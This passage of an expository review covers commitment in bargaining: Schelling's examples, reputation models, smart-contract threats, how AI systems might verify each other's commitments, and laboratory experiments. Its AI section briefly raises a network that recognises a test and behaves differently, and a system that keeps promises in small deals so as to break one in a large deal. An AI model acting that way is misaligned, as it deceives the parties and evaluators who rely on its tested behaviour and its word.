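If B learns of A's commitment in time, B will look for a way to undo it. B has to give in only if A cannot accept less later, so A gains little from a commitment that either of them can cancel, evade or explain away.

### Buying a release from a contract

In Schelling's house sale, the third party collects the buyer's $5,000 only if the buyer pays more than $16,000. Schelling noticed that the seller can therefore offer the third party a modest sum, say $100, to cancel the bet, and threaten to sell the house for $16,000 otherwise. The third party would get nothing from that sale, so it does better to take the $100. The buyer is then free to pay more, and the seller can go back to holding out for $19,000.

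Schelling called the forfeit a "transfer cost" rather than a "real cost" because it only moves money from the buyer to the third party. The buyer, seller and third party together lose nothing by cancelling it, so if all three can negotiate, the range of possible prices is as wide as before the bet. The contract mainly changes whom the seller has to persuade, and the buyer hopes the third party will be harder to reach or less willing to concede.

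One remedy is to make release from the commitment expensive, for instance by betting with many people. Suppose the buyer bets $50 with each of 100 people, and the seller would have to spend $50 to find each one and persuade them to cancel. At a price of $17,500, the buyer would gain $2,500 before paying any forfeits, so he would agree only if the seller had got more than half the bets cancelled. The seller would spend over $2,500 to raise the price by $1,500.

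Another remedy is a third party that never renegotiates. In the royalty contract described earlier, A promises an outsider 98 of the 100 units if there is a deal. B can threaten to refuse every deal unless the outsider cuts its claim to 50, and an outsider with nothing else at stake would rather have 50 units than none. Schelling imagined firms that specialise in buying such royalties and depend on a reputation for never giving way. If such a firm makes a profit of one unit per contract, it will give up the 50 units rather than renegotiate only if its reputation protects the profits of more than 50 later contracts. A firm that backs many small bargains is therefore more reliable than one that backs a few large ones.

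The law can also make a commitment less binding. Holden and Malani (2019) note in *Can Blockchain Solve the Hold-up Problem in Contracts?* that courts dislike liquidated damages, which are sums a contract sets in advance for a party to pay if it breaks the contract, and that the parties can renegotiate them.

The parties can also get around a contract without cancelling it. If a buyer has bet that he won't pay more than $16,000 for a house, he could pay $16,000 for the house and another $1,500 for the curtains. Similarly, Schelling pointed out that an employer can offer a union fringe benefits that nobody can convert into a wage figure. The union can then settle without visibly retreating from its wage demand, but an employer who knows this in advance will find the demand less convincing.

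### Sending an agent

A party can also bind itself by letting someone else negotiate. The agent may have instructions that are hard to change, or its own reasons to stand firm. In Schelling's example, an insurance company can threaten to sue more convincingly than a private motorist because it has to protect its reputation for the next accident. A party could also hire an agent whose salary depends on carrying out a threat and who bears none of the resulting losses.

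Secret instructions have the same weakness as any other commitment that B can't see. If A secretly orders its agent to refuse anything below 40 units, B still bases its offer only on what it expects the agent to accept.

Katz (1991) showed in *Game-Playing Agents* that, under certain conditions, secret contracts with agents don't change a game's Nash equilibrium outcomes. Everyone must know that some contract would solve the usual problems of employing an agent, and that the agent and the employer have the same preferences over income and effort. Katz thought that these conditions typically fail. Terms meant only to motivate the agent or share risk may then bind the agent as a side effect. For example, a lawyer who gets a third of whatever she wins above $50,000 gains nothing by settling for $50,000, and the other side may guess this if lawyers are usually paid that way.

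Secrecy may also be imperfect. *Unobserved Delegation* lists the probability of being observed among the factors that determine whether hidden delegation benefits the delegator. Suppose A orders its agent to refuse less than 99 units, and B has a one-in-four chance of finding out before it makes its offer. B offers 99 if it finds out, so A averages about 25 units even if B otherwise offers only 1, which the agent refuses.

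Instructions that A can change are also a weak commitment. If B offers 10 units and A can telephone the agent, A will tell the agent to accept, because 10 units are better than none. A penalty in the agent's contract doesn't prevent this if A and the agent can agree to waive it. So Schelling's messenger has to be too far away to consult A before time runs out.

People also give up authority to protect themselves from threats. Schelling mentions police officers who carry numbered tickets they can't erase. An officer who writes down the licence number before speaking to the driver can no longer give in to him. Some trucks carry signs saying the driver doesn't control the alarm and locks, and at Yale instructors could not change a grade once it was on record. These arrangements are simple enough for the other party to understand at a glance.

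### A reputation for stubbornness

A party with no contract or agent to bind it can stake its reputation on a demand. Schelling observed that this works only if both the first demand and the final settlement become public. An opponent with no audience of its own may therefore insist on secret talks, and if both sides fear a stalemate, they may agree to secrecy.

An opponent can also give the committed party an excuse to retreat. If a union has pledged to accept only a rise in line with productivity, the employer can argue that "productivity" has several meanings and that a smaller rise fits one of them. Schelling advised that when an opponent is ready to make a moderate concession, the other side should help him show that it fits his earlier position. Otherwise he may refuse for fear of looking weak.

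Reputation can matter even in a single negotiation if each party is unsure how stubborn the other is. In *Bargaining and Reputation*, Abreu and Gul (2000) studied two bargainers, each with a small chance of being stubborn. A stubborn party always demands the same share and refuses anything less. Ordinary parties want as much as they can get, as soon as possible.

An ordinary party has good reason to imitate a stubborn one. If it changes its demand, it reveals that it is ordinary, while its opponent may still be stubborn. The opponent then holds out, and the ordinary party does best to give in almost at once. When the parties can make offers frequently, bargaining therefore becomes a war of attrition in which each party's only real choice is when to accept the other's demand.

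The rate at which each party gives in follows from the other's choice between conceding and waiting. Let A demand a share *a* and B a share *b*, where *a* + *b* is greater than 1, and let *r*<sub>B</sub> be the rate at which delay reduces the value of a deal to B. If B concedes now, it gets 1 − *a*. Waiting costs B *r*<sub>B</sub>(1 − *a*) per unit of time. But if A concedes first, B gets *b* instead of 1 − *a*, a gain of *a* + *b* − 1. If A concedes at the rate λ<sub>A</sub>, B is indifferent between conceding and waiting only when

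λ<sub>A</sub>(*a* + *b* − 1) = *r*<sub>B</sub>(1 − *a*), or λ<sub>A</sub> = *r*<sub>B</sub>(1 − *a*)/(*a* + *b* − 1).

If A conceded more slowly than this rate, an ordinary B would give up, and if A conceded faster, B would always wait a little longer. B's rate follows from the same formula with A and B swapped.

Suppose each party demands 60 units of a 100-unit surplus, and each day of delay reduces the value of any share by 1 per cent. If B waits a day instead of conceding, it loses 1 per cent of the 40 units it would have received, or 0.4 units. To make up for this, there must be a 2 per cent chance that A concedes that day, which would give B 20 more units. The same reasoning applies to A, so each party concedes at a rate of 2 per cent a day.

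Stubborn parties never concede, so the longer a party holds out, the more likely it is to be stubborn. Suppose B thinks there is a 5 per cent chance that A is stubborn, and A thinks there is a 1 per cent chance that B is. If each also saw a 2 per cent chance each day that the other would concede, B would be certain that A was stubborn after A had held out for about 150 days. B would have to hold out for about 230 days before A was certain about B.

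This can't be an equilibrium. On day 150, an ordinary B would realise that A will never concede, and would give in immediately. Just before that day, an ordinary A would therefore stop conceding at 2 per cent a day and wait for B to give in. Both parties must become certain at the same time that the other will never concede, so B must concede with some probability at the start.

B does this by conceding at once with a probability of 80 per cent. Out of 100 parties in B's position, 20 then hold out, and one of those 20 is stubborn. If B is still holding out, it therefore has a 5 per cent chance of being stubborn, the same as A, and the two are evenly matched from then on.

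Levin (2006), in lecture notes also called *Bargaining and Reputation*, gives the general formula. Let *z*<sub>A</sub> and *z*<sub>B</sub> be the probabilities that A and B are stubborn. If B is the one that would take longer to prove itself stubborn, it concedes at once with probability

1 − *z*<sub>B</sub>/*z*<sub>A</sub><sup>*m*</sup>, where *m* = λ<sub>B</sub>/λ<sub>A</sub>.

When the rates are equal, *m* is 1 and the formula gives 1 − 0.01/0.05, or 80 per cent. The table shows this case and three others, assuming that both parties lose equally from delay. The averages are for ordinary parties.

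| Demands (A, B) | Chance of being stubborn (A, B) | Who concedes at once | A's average | B's average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60, 60 | 5%, 1% | B, 80% of the time | 56 | 40 |
| 60, 60 | 5%, 5% | Neither | 40 | 40 |
| 80, 60 | 5%, 1% | A, 50% of the time | 40 | 40 |
| 99, 50 | 5%, 1% | A, 95% of the time | 50 | 47 |

In the second case, neither party has to catch up, so they usually hold out, for about 25 days on average. Each would get 50 units from an immediate even split, but gets only 40 on average because of the delay. They almost always agree in the end, since both are stubborn in only one in 400 negotiations.

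A greedy demand weakens the party that makes it. If A demands 80 instead of 60, B loses less by waiting and gains more if A gives in. A then needs to concede at a rate of only half a per cent a day to keep B waiting, so A takes longer to convince B that it is stubborn than B takes to convince A. If A demands 99 and B answers with 50, A nearly always backs down at once, even though A is five times as likely as B to be stubborn.

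When stubborn parties are rare on both sides and might make many different demands, the delay almost disappears. Abreu and Gul show that patience then determines the division, with A's share approaching *r*<sub>B</sub>/(*r*<sub>A</sub> + *r*<sub>B</sub>). Equally patient parties divide the surplus evenly, and A gets two thirds if B is twice as impatient. They would get roughly the same shares by taking turns making frequent offers.

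A first mover can therefore expect much less from a reputation that both parties can build than from an unbreakable commitment. But Schelling's result holds again if only one party might be stubborn. In an earlier analysis by Myerson, which Abreu and Gul build on, a party known to be ordinary accepts the full demand of a possibly stubborn party almost immediately, however small the chance that the party is stubborn.

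The model depends on the kind of stubbornness the parties expect. Suppose a stubborn A demands 60 units but would accept 48. B may then offer 48 to find out which type it faces, and the details of the bargaining procedure can affect the outcome again. Abreu and Gul acknowledge that critics may object to a theory in which slight irrationality determines the result, but they reply that other theories depend on slight impatience in the same way.

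Delay can also persist when parties have private information. *Reputational Bargaining and Inefficient Technology Adoption* (Pei and Vairo, 2023) adds a seller whose production cost the buyer doesn't know. Suppose the cost is either 20 or 60 and the buyer offers 40. A high-cost seller would lose money by accepting, so he can hold out without pretending to be stubborn. A low-cost seller is tempted to copy him, and only a delay makes copying unattractive. If the two costs are far enough apart and the low cost is likely enough, the delay remains even when stubborn types are very rare.

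The theory depends on bargainers imitating stubborn types, and Embrey, Fréchette and Lehrer report in *Bargaining and reputation* that participants in their laboratory experiments did so.

### Programs that execute themselves

A *smart contract* is a program on a blockchain, a record that many computers maintain together. Once its creator has put it there, they can no longer change or stop it. Anyone can read the program, and it can hold money and pay it out automatically.

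Such a program could fix the weakness in Schelling's bet. Suppose A deposits 99 units in a program that destroys the deposit if A accepts less than 99 of the 100 units. Nobody receives the forfeit, so B has no third party to pay for a release. But the program can act only on what it can detect, so A could officially take 99 units, privately hand back 40, and keep the deposit.

Holden and Malani argued that smart contracts could apply liquidated damages without a court. In an earlier version of their paper, they suggested that the technology could make original contracts impossible to renegotiate. They recognised that courts might obstruct this, but thought judges might accept such contracts between sophisticated parties who had chosen them in advance. They disclosed in their paper that both had consulted for a blockchain startup, and stated that this had no bearing on the question.

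Hall-Andersen and Schwartzbach (2021), in *Game theory on the blockchain*, modelled a smart contract as a way for a player to remove some of its own later moves. If only one player has a contract, that player becomes a Stackelberg leader. If two players have contracts, the first player can make its contract depend on the second player's contract and punish the second player for choosing the wrong one. They concluded that being able to deploy a contract first is never a disadvantage, because a player can always deploy an empty one.

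*Which Games are Unaffected by Absolute Commitments?* (Landis and Schwartzbach, 2023) gives an example in which one player has a coin and can keep it or hand it over. The other player can then start a nuclear war. Without contracts, the first player keeps the coin, since nobody would start a war over it. But if the second player can first deploy a program that starts the war unless the first player hands over the coin, the first player hands it over.

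The player who commits first can also stop others from protecting themselves. Landis and Schwartzbach imagine a new British prime minister who must write secret orders telling submarine commanders whether to retaliate after a nuclear attack. An enemy that can read the orders has already told its submarines to strike if the orders call for retaliation. The prime minister can no longer deter the enemy by promising to retaliate, because the promise would trigger an attack.

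A program can make this kind of threat by checking whether the other player has deployed one particular contract, much as Tennenholtz's programs check for an exact copy of themselves. It doesn't need to work out how every other program would behave. Finding the best threat may be harder. Hall-Andersen and Schwartzbach found an efficient method for games with two contracts in which every player sees all earlier moves, but proved that the general problem is computationally intractable.

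Conditional contracts can also help a first mover whose consent isn't needed. When a builder could choose between two landowners, committing first was a mistake because the other landowner could undercut the first. Landis and Schwartzbach (2024), in *Optimal MEV Extraction Using Absolute Commitments*, found a way to prevent this undercutting. They compare the miners who decide which trades to add to a blockchain with popsicle vendors along a one-way boardwalk. Suppose a customer values a popsicle at 100 units, and walking on to the next vendor reduces her gain by a tenth. Without commitments, the first vendor can charge only 10, because she could walk on, get a popsicle for nothing and gain 90.

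Now suppose the first vendor can deploy a contract that undercuts any rival who refuses to commit to an even higher price. The rivals would have sold nothing anyway, so they lose nothing by complying. The first vendor can then charge almost 100.

In 2024, Landis and Schwartzbach thought nobody could yet carry out this attack, partly because most blockchains can run only a limited range of instructions. They published it as a warning about what more capable systems might allow. But their earlier paper suggested that some contracts already in use might be vulnerable to attacks of this general kind.

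In some games, committing first gives no advantage. For example, if all players prefer the same outcome and would reach it without contracts, no threat can improve on it. Landis and Schwartzbach compared two schemes for holding a buyer's payment until the seller delivers. Contracts have no effect in one scheme, but in the other, a seller who commits first can force the buyer to dispute the delivery of goods that actually arrived, which costs the buyer a deposit. So it may be possible to design rules that remove the first mover's advantage.

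Real blockchains also depend on the parties that run them, so a program that can't be altered can still fail to bind its owner in time. Sun, Stephenson and colleagues (2023), in *Cooperative AI via Decentralized Commitment Devices*, note that whoever orders the transactions can see other people's commitments and insert its own just before or after them. They also expect some parties to try to move first by attacking the network to block rivals' commitments.

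### AI systems that bind themselves

Software might also make its owner's intentions easier to check. *Commitment games with conditional information revelation* suggests that computer systems could be much better than people at showing others how they work and at making sophisticated conditional commitments. Leskelä examined how advanced AI systems might do this in *Commitment and credibility in multipolar AI scenarios* (2020) and concluded that every method had potentially serious drawbacks.

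The most direct way for systems to verify each other's commitments is to read each other's code. Leskelä noted that this idea dates from a time when researchers expected advanced AI to have a compact, understandable design. Systems trained in complex environments may be as opaque to each other as human brains are, or more so, since people at least share an evolutionary history. Systems might later redesign themselves to be readable if that let them make better deals. But before becoming transparent, a system could have changed something in its surroundings, such as by setting up another program to act for it.

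To rely on A's code, B would have to know that the code it inspected will make A's decisions and will refuse a low offer. It would also have to know that A can't replace the code or negotiate through some other system.

A cryptographic proof can show that a particular network produced a particular result, without requiring the other party to trust the network's owner. Sun and colleagues reported in 2023 that such proofs worked for networks as large as GPT-2, a language model from 2019, but made the networks 10 to 20 times slower to run. Most blockchain systems in use at the time relied on monitoring and penalties instead. A proof that A ran a certain network also doesn't show B how that network will respond to a low offer.

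Readers of Leskelä's post suggested that each system could test a copy of the other in made-up situations, such as one where the copy could betray its partner. Another reader thought that examining a large neural network might be easier than hiding intentions in it, and that a system could use a blockchain to commit itself to a network that others had already checked. These are conjectures, and a network that recognised the test could behave differently.

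AI systems might also bind themselves through training or successors. DiGiovanni's suggestions include training a successor to follow a particular decision theory and writing norms of impartial bargaining into a document that others can audit. A system could also keep its commitment to a demand separate from the rules for renegotiating it. His model assumes that agents' commitments are fully credible, so it doesn't show that any of these methods would work.

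A successor raises the same problem as a human agent with secret instructions, because the other party has to know what the successor was trained to do. Leskelä suggested creating a delegate for a single negotiation and letting the other party observe its training. But carrying out the deal may require a more capable system, whose intentions are harder to check.

Systems that can't verify each other might pay a much more powerful system to act as arbitrator and verify them. Leskelä doubted that this would be cheap, since even a much more capable mind may not understand a complex one. Researchers still can't fully explain the behaviour of a worm with 302 neurons, although one reader objected that researchers know how the neurons connect but not how strong the connections are. If the arbitrator cost more to run than the parties would gain from reliable commitments, they would have no reason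 to build it.

A reputation for keeping promises might require fewer resources, but Leskelä thought it would be unreliable when the stakes rise over time. A system may keep its word in small deals so that it can break it in a large one, especially if it expects few deals afterwards. Another reader replied that if everyone knew this, fewer dishonest systems would act honestly in small deals, so honesty in those deals would become better evidence of character.

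Simple automatic devices avoid much of this difficulty. Leskelä's example is Soviet nuclear control systems, which could presumably launch a retaliatory strike with little human involvement. The other side can understand such a device without understanding the people who built it. But a simple device can't represent a complicated agreement, and it may respond to a false alarm.

These devices suit threats better than cooperation, whereas the reverse is true of most other methods. Two systems that both want a deal will help each other verify it. A system that demands 99 of 100 units needs its opponent to spend time and money confirming that the demand is unbreakable, which the opponent has little reason to do. As Leskelä points out, a kidnapper could hardly hire a lawyer to draw up an enforceable contract to kill the hostages. But a kidnapper who can set a bomb with a visible timer doesn't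 need the contract.

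## How people respond to commitments in experiments

Even an unbreakable commitment that the other party sees in time will fail if that party would rather have nothing than give way. Schelling allowed for a seller who keeps his house out of spite, and laboratory experiments suggest that such people are common.

Most of the evidence comes from the ultimatum game, which economists have run with real money since 1982. A 2014 survey by Werner Güth and Martin Kocher, cited in *Commitment in sequential bargaining*, found that proposers offer 40 to 50 per cent on average and that responders are very likely to reject offers of 20 per cent or less. A responder who refuses 20 units out of 100 leaves both parties worse off, so neither self-interest nor concern for the total gain can explain the refusal.

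Frequent refusals make greedy demands unprofitable. They protect responders in much the same way as a policy of refusing at random, although responders may refuse out of anger rather than calculation.

The rules of an ultimatum game prevent the proposer from making a second offer, so the proposer hasn't chosen to be bound. People might react differently to someone who chooses to commit, and several experiments have let participants make that choice.

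### Letting the responder commit first

For *Commitment in sequential bargaining*, Nadine Chlaß and Topi Miettinen had 288 students in Jena, Germany, bargain in pairs over how to divide 12 euros in whole euros. If a pair did not agree, the proposer got 2 euros and the responder got nothing, so the surplus from agreeing was 10 euros. Each student kept the same role for 16 rounds and met a different opponent in each. A third of the students played each of the game's three versions.

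- **Ultimatum:** The responder chose the lowest share he or she would accept, and the proposer made an offer without seeing it.
- **Responder commits:** The proposer saw the responder's minimum before making an offer, and the responder could no longer accept less.
- **Both can commit:** Both parties chose a minimum at the same time, and then saw each other's before the proposer made an offer.

If the students cared only about money, the proposer would keep all 12 euros in the ultimatum version. In the second version, the responder would commit to 10 and leave the proposer with the 2 euros they could get anyway. The responder would do the same when both can commit because, as in Miettinen and Perea's theory, committing can't help the proposer and may hurt them. But any two commitments that add up to 12 and give the proposer at least 2 euros also form an equilibrium.

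No responder committed to 10 euros. Commitments averaged about 6.4 euros by the paper's estimate, which treats a commitment of 6 as lying anywhere between 6 and 6.99, so the average in whole euros was probably close to 6, or half of the 12 euros. Responders still used their power to some extent, since they would accept about 4 euros in the ultimatum version. This difference was already clear in the first round.

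When only responders could commit, they demanded little more as they gained experience. Their commitments rose by about one cent per round, and at that rate would have taken more than 300 rounds to reach 10 euros. Towards the end, about four in five of these commitments were for 5 or 6 euros. Proposers' demands in the ultimatum version rose three times as fast, and seven proposers tried at least once to keep 10 euros or more.

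When both parties could commit, proposers committed too, although in theory they shouldn't have. In the last rounds, nearly everyone in both roles committed to 5 or 6 euros, and their commitments almost never clashed. The even split seems to have served as the kind of conspicuous number Schelling thought bargainers rely on.

This result doesn't refute the view that bargaining ends in deadlock when both sides can commit. In Ellingsen and Miettinen's 2008 model, deadlock occurs because commitments are costly and sometimes fail, whereas the students' commitments were free and always held.

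### Where the responders' gain came from

The table compares what selfish players should earn with what the students were earning by the end, in euros. The observed figures are estimates from a statistical model, so the two in the last column add up to slightly more than 12.

| | Ultimatum | Responder commits | Both can commit |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Proposer, predicted** | 12 | 2 | 2 |
| **Proposer, observed** | 5.9 | 5.7 | 6.1 |
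| **Responder, predicted** | 0 | 10 | 10 |
| **Responder, observed** | 3.6 | 5.9 | 6.0 |

By the end, responders earned about 2.3 euros more than in the ultimatum version when they alone could commit, and 2.4 euros more when both parties could. But proposers lost almost nothing. Their earnings did not differ significantly between the ultimatum version and the other two. (The paper's conclusion states that responders earned more than proposers when only responders could commit, but its results show no significant difference.)

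Most of the responders' gain came from more frequent agreement. By the end, pairs agreed 21 percentage points more often than in the ultimatum version when only the responder could commit, and 26 points more often when both could. Each agreement gives a pair 10 euros more than an impasse, so the 21-point increase is worth an average of 2.1 euros per game, nearly all of the responders' gain.

Commitment therefore helped responders, but most of their gain did not come from proposers, whereas in Schelling's argument it does. Part of the benefit may have come from better information, because proposers in the ultimatum version had to guess what the responder would accept, while those in the other versions could see a minimum. The experiment didn't include a version in which responders announced a minimum without being bound by it, which would have separated the effect of information from that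 of commitment.

Measured by surplus, responders who could commit asked for slightly more than proposers in the ultimatum version. Committed responders claimed about 6 euros and ultimatum proposers about 7.2, but a proposer would have had 2 euros without a deal. Proposers were therefore trying to gain about 5.2 of the 10 euros of surplus, and responders about 6. Chlaß and Miettinen conclude that the responders were less aggressive, which is true of the total sums claimed.

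The students seem to have treated the full 12 euros as the amount to divide. An even split of the surplus would have given the proposer 7 euros and the responder 5, but most commitments were around 6 euros.

People also stay close to an even split when the responder's power comes from something other than a commitment. In *Bargaining under a deadline*, Gneezy, Haruvy and Roth (2003) studied a "reverse" ultimatum game, in which the proposer can raise an offer that the responder refuses. A selfish proposer would always rather add one more unit than end the game, so the responder should be able to hold out for almost everything. In practice, proposers got slightly less than half.

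### Why nobody asked for 10 euros

Chlaß and Miettinen consider four explanations. The most familiar, that people dislike inequality, explains why responders refuse small offers and why so many commitments were for half the money. But Chlaß and Miettinen argue it doesn't explain why committed responders stayed closer to half than ultimatum proposers did, since the two groups had almost the same incentives.

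Another possible explanation is that people make mistakes, and make more of them when a mistake loses them less money, which economists model as a *quantal response equilibrium*. If a responder commits to 9 euros, the proposer gets 3 euros by giving in and 2 by refusing, so refusing loses the proposer only 1 euro. A responder who expects some proposers to refuse has a reason to ask for less. This explanation fits the version in which only responders could commit. When both can commit, the model predicts lower commitments from proposers than from responders, because proposers do better to wait, but the two groups' commitments were indistinguishable in the final round.

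The third explanation is *reciprocity*, the tendency to be kind to those who treat us well and hurt those who treat us badly. Chlaß and Miettinen adapt a model by James Cox and colleagues, in which a person resents an opponent whose move has left that person unable to get at least half. For example, a resentful person might count each euro the opponent gets as a loss of two thirds of a euro.

| Choice | Value of giving in | Value of refusing |
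|---|---|---|
| Responder offered 4 euros | 4 − ⅔ × 8 = −1.33 | 0 − ⅔ × 2 = −1.33 |
| Proposer facing a commitment to 7 | 5 − ⅔ × 7 = 0.33 | 2 |
| Proposer facing a commitment to 6 | 6 (no resentment) | 2 |

The responder will accept as little as 4 euros, so a proposer in the ultimatum version can keep 8. But the proposer will refuse if the responder commits to 7, so a responder who can commit does best to ask for 6. These predictions are fairly close to what the students did.

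The same person accepts 4 euros as responder but refuses 5 as proposer because a proposer who refuses still gets 2 euros. In this example, the party with the advantage gains 6 of the 10 euros of surplus in both games. If both parties got nothing without a deal, then under the same model whichever party had the advantage could keep 7.2 of the 12 euros. So if reciprocity explains the difference between the two games, that difference should disappear when the disagreement payoffs are equal, which a further experiment could check.

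The fourth explanation is that people care about equal opportunities. In the ultimatum version, a proposer can choose from a dozen divisions with different payoffs, while a responder can only accept or refuse the one offered. People who object to this inequality should want the responder to receive some compensation, but less of it when the responder can make a commitment, because the commitment narrows the proposer's options.

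The students answered a questionnaire about how they judge moral questions. In the ultimatum version, responders who relied more on arguments about equal rights demanded more. This link disappeared in the versions with commitment. When only responders could commit, proposers who relied more on these arguments asked for less for themselves, but this effect weakened as the responder's commitment rose and, by the paper's figures, vanished at about 6 euros.

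This evidence is suggestive but correlational, and because the paper examined six kinds of moral reasoning, some links could have appeared by chance. Contrary to expectation, proposers who cared about equal rights demanded more for themselves in the early rounds of the ultimatum version.

No responder committed to 10 euros, so the experiment didn't measure how many proposers would have accepted that commitment. It would have earned responders more on average than a guaranteed 6 euros if more than 60 per cent of proposers had accepted. Responders may have been right to think that too few would, or they may have been too cautious.

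### Choosing how firmly to bind oneself

In *Pre-Commitment in Bargaining with Endogenous Credibility*, Chen, Wang and Zong (2023) let responders decide how strong to make their commitments, whereas the students in Jena could not choose a weak one. Before the proposer made an offer, the responder chose a minimum and a penalty for accepting less.

As with the house buyer's bet, such a commitment is fully credible only if the cost makes accepting any offer below the minimum worse than no deal. Fewer than 40 per cent of responders chose a cost that high, even though proposers were more likely to give in, and offered more, when responders did. Women and people who disliked inequality were significantly more likely to make partial commitments.

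A responder might choose a low cost to leave room for a deal if the proposer turns out to be stubborn. Chen and colleagues tested this explanation by telling some responders the smallest share the proposer would accept, and concluded that it was probably not the reason. As Chlaß and Miettinen describe the experiment, responders' commitments didn't change when they knew what the proposer had committed to. In Jena, by contrast, responders asked for about a third of a euro less when proposers could commit too.

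People may also need time to realise that committing themselves can give them bargaining power. Palacio García and Cortés Aguilar (2010) tested threats in the hawk-dove game, also called Chicken, and found that participants did not realise this in the first period.

Commitments through delegates show a similar pattern. Yang (2021), in *Experiments on the hold-up problem and delegation*, studied a game in which an investor pays to create a surplus and a proposer then suggests how to divide it. The proposer can offer the investor less than the investment cost, and an investor who expects this won't invest. To prevent such low offers, the investor can pay a delegate in a way that makes the delegate refuse them. The proposer can also hire a delegate who has no incentive to make them.

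The contracts that theory predicts appeared in only about 40 per cent of interactions. Where they did, investment was significantly higher and exploitation was less common. Yang also reviewed 26 earlier experiments on this problem. In all of them, people invested too little, but more than they would have if they had expected others to act purely selfishly.

In each of these experiments, many people did not fully use their commitment power. This makes the first-mover advantage smaller in practice than in theory, but it may also prevent some of the clashes that the theory predicts. The evidence on clashes is limited. Hoffmann, Mihm and Weimann (2014) tested a model by Kai Konrad and Marcel Thum in *To Commit or not to Commit?* In the model, a commitment by one side makes agreement on a shared project less likely when neither side knows the other's costs. The predicted effect was no longer statistically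 significant once they allowed for motives other than money.

All these commitments depended on rules or contracts. Participants in Embrey, Fréchette and Lehrer's experiments on reputation did imitate stubborn bargainers, so people may find it easier to act stubbornly than to choose a penalty that makes them stubborn.

### Punishing the person behind the demand

A first mover needs to know whether people refuse a demand because it leaves them too little or because they want to punish whoever made it. If they want to punish, a demand should succeed more often when nobody seems responsible for it.

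In Fershtman and Gneezy's *Strategic delegation* (2001), some players in an ultimatum game bargained through delegates. The proposer's share rose when a delegate made the offer, whether the proposer had to use one or chose to. The delegate did not bind the proposer, so commitment can't explain the increase. A likely reason is that responders no longer blamed the proposer for a low offer, or were reluctant to punish the delegate.

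Using a delegate reduced the responder's share when the proposer could not observe the arrangement, because proposers expected delegates to be more willing to accept tough offers. Theory suggests that a delegate with secret instructions should make no difference. According to Chlaß and Miettinen, delegates helped either side when the opponent could see the delegate's incentives.

Yang found more direct evidence that delegation shifts blame. In one of her experiments, a participant could divide money equally among four people, favour himself and a delegate at the expense of the other two, or let the delegate decide. When the participant delegated, recipients punished unfair decisions less and rewarded fair ones less.

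In *Information-Signaling in Pre-Trial Bargaining* (Guerra, Lavie and Turrini, 2025), 2,041 people in the United Kingdom each tried to settle a dispute over a defective phone with a computer program instead of another person. The participants knew that the program would act rationally.

About a third of the participants played buyers, each suing a robot seller over a defect worth either 150 or 50 points. Only the seller knew which, but the buyer knew that the higher value was twice as likely. A trial would award the buyer the full value and cost each side 30 points, so settling would save them 60 points in total.

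The robot kept the whole saving from avoiding a trial. It offered 120 points when the defect was worth 150 and 20 points when it was worth 50, exactly what the buyer would have had left after a trial. Buyers still accepted about 92 per cent of the offers of 120. In ordinary ultimatum games, responders often refuse offers that give them no part of the surplus.

Guerra and colleagues suggest that people care less about fairness when they deal with a robot. Their result fits that idea but doesn't establish it, because no group of buyers faced a human seller. The offer may also not have looked unfair, since a buyer could not have got more than 120 points at trial and, before hearing the offer, could have expected only about 87 on average. The legal setting may have mattered too. In earlier research they cite, people offered a third to a half of the money in ordinary ultimatum games, but only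 about a sixth of the surplus in games about lawsuits.

Buyers accepted only 13.9 per cent of the offers of 20 points, well below the 38 per cent that theory predicts. A buyer who thought the defect might be worth 150 had a good reason to go to trial, so the low acceptance rate doesn't show that buyers wanted to punish the robot.

In another version, the robot backed its low offers by committing to pay the value of the defect to a research fund as well as to the buyer if the buyer refused. A seller with a major defect would risk losing 150 points, while one with a minor defect would risk only 50, so the commitment was evidence that the defect was minor. Acceptance of low offers rose to 19.4 per cent, below the predicted 68 per cent.

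The robot's ability to commit also unexpectedly made buyers less likely to accept offers that came without a commitment. The robot never attached one to its offers of 120, and buyers who knew that it could have done so accepted 86 per cent of those offers instead of 92 per cent. They may have taken the missing commitment as a bad sign, although the offer was as good as before. A party that could bind itself but doesn't may therefore have fewer of its offers accepted.

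The delegate experiments compared similar offers with and without someone to blame, so they are better evidence than the robot experiment that people refuse offers partly to punish a person. If this is right, a first mover does better when its demand seems to come from a statute, a distant board or a program than when it has obviously chosen to bind itself. In many of Schelling's examples, the demand does seem to come from elsewhere. But the other party may still blame the first mover for choosing the commitment device, as customers blame a company that gives its complaints staff no authority.

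### Small stakes and student bargainers

The students in Jena earned a median of 11 euros, and participants in the robot experiment earned an average of £1.62, of which £1.18 was a fixed fee. At these stakes, punishing a greedy opponent costs little. A student who refuses 4 euros gives up about the price of lunch, whereas Schelling's seller would give up $1,000 by refusing to sell his house for $16,000.

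Whether people would still punish a greedy first mover at high stakes depends on how the wish to punish grows with the stakes. In the reciprocity model, multiplying every sum by 1,000 doesn't change behavior, because the satisfaction of hurting a greedy opponent grows as fast as its cost. If it grows more slowly, people will give in more often when the stakes are high, and the first mover's position will be closer to the one Schelling described. We can't tell which is true from an experiment that always divides 12 euros.

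The results may also depend on who is bargaining and for whom. Guerra and colleagues' participants were representative of the UK population by age, sex and ethnicity, but they were dealing with robots in a lawsuit. The students in Jena bargained for themselves, whereas a union official or diplomat bargains for other people, who may be angry if he rejects a deal that would have benefited them or accepts humiliating terms. It isn't clear which pressure is usually stronger.

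The games were also unusually transparent. Both students knew they were dividing 12 euros, so 6 was an obvious number for each to insist on. A buyer and a seller who don't know each other's limits may have no such number, and the seller may not be able to tell whether a buyer who names a price of $16,000 is being greedy. When fairness hardly mattered, as in Huck and Müller's experiment on noisy observation, tough leaders usually got their way.
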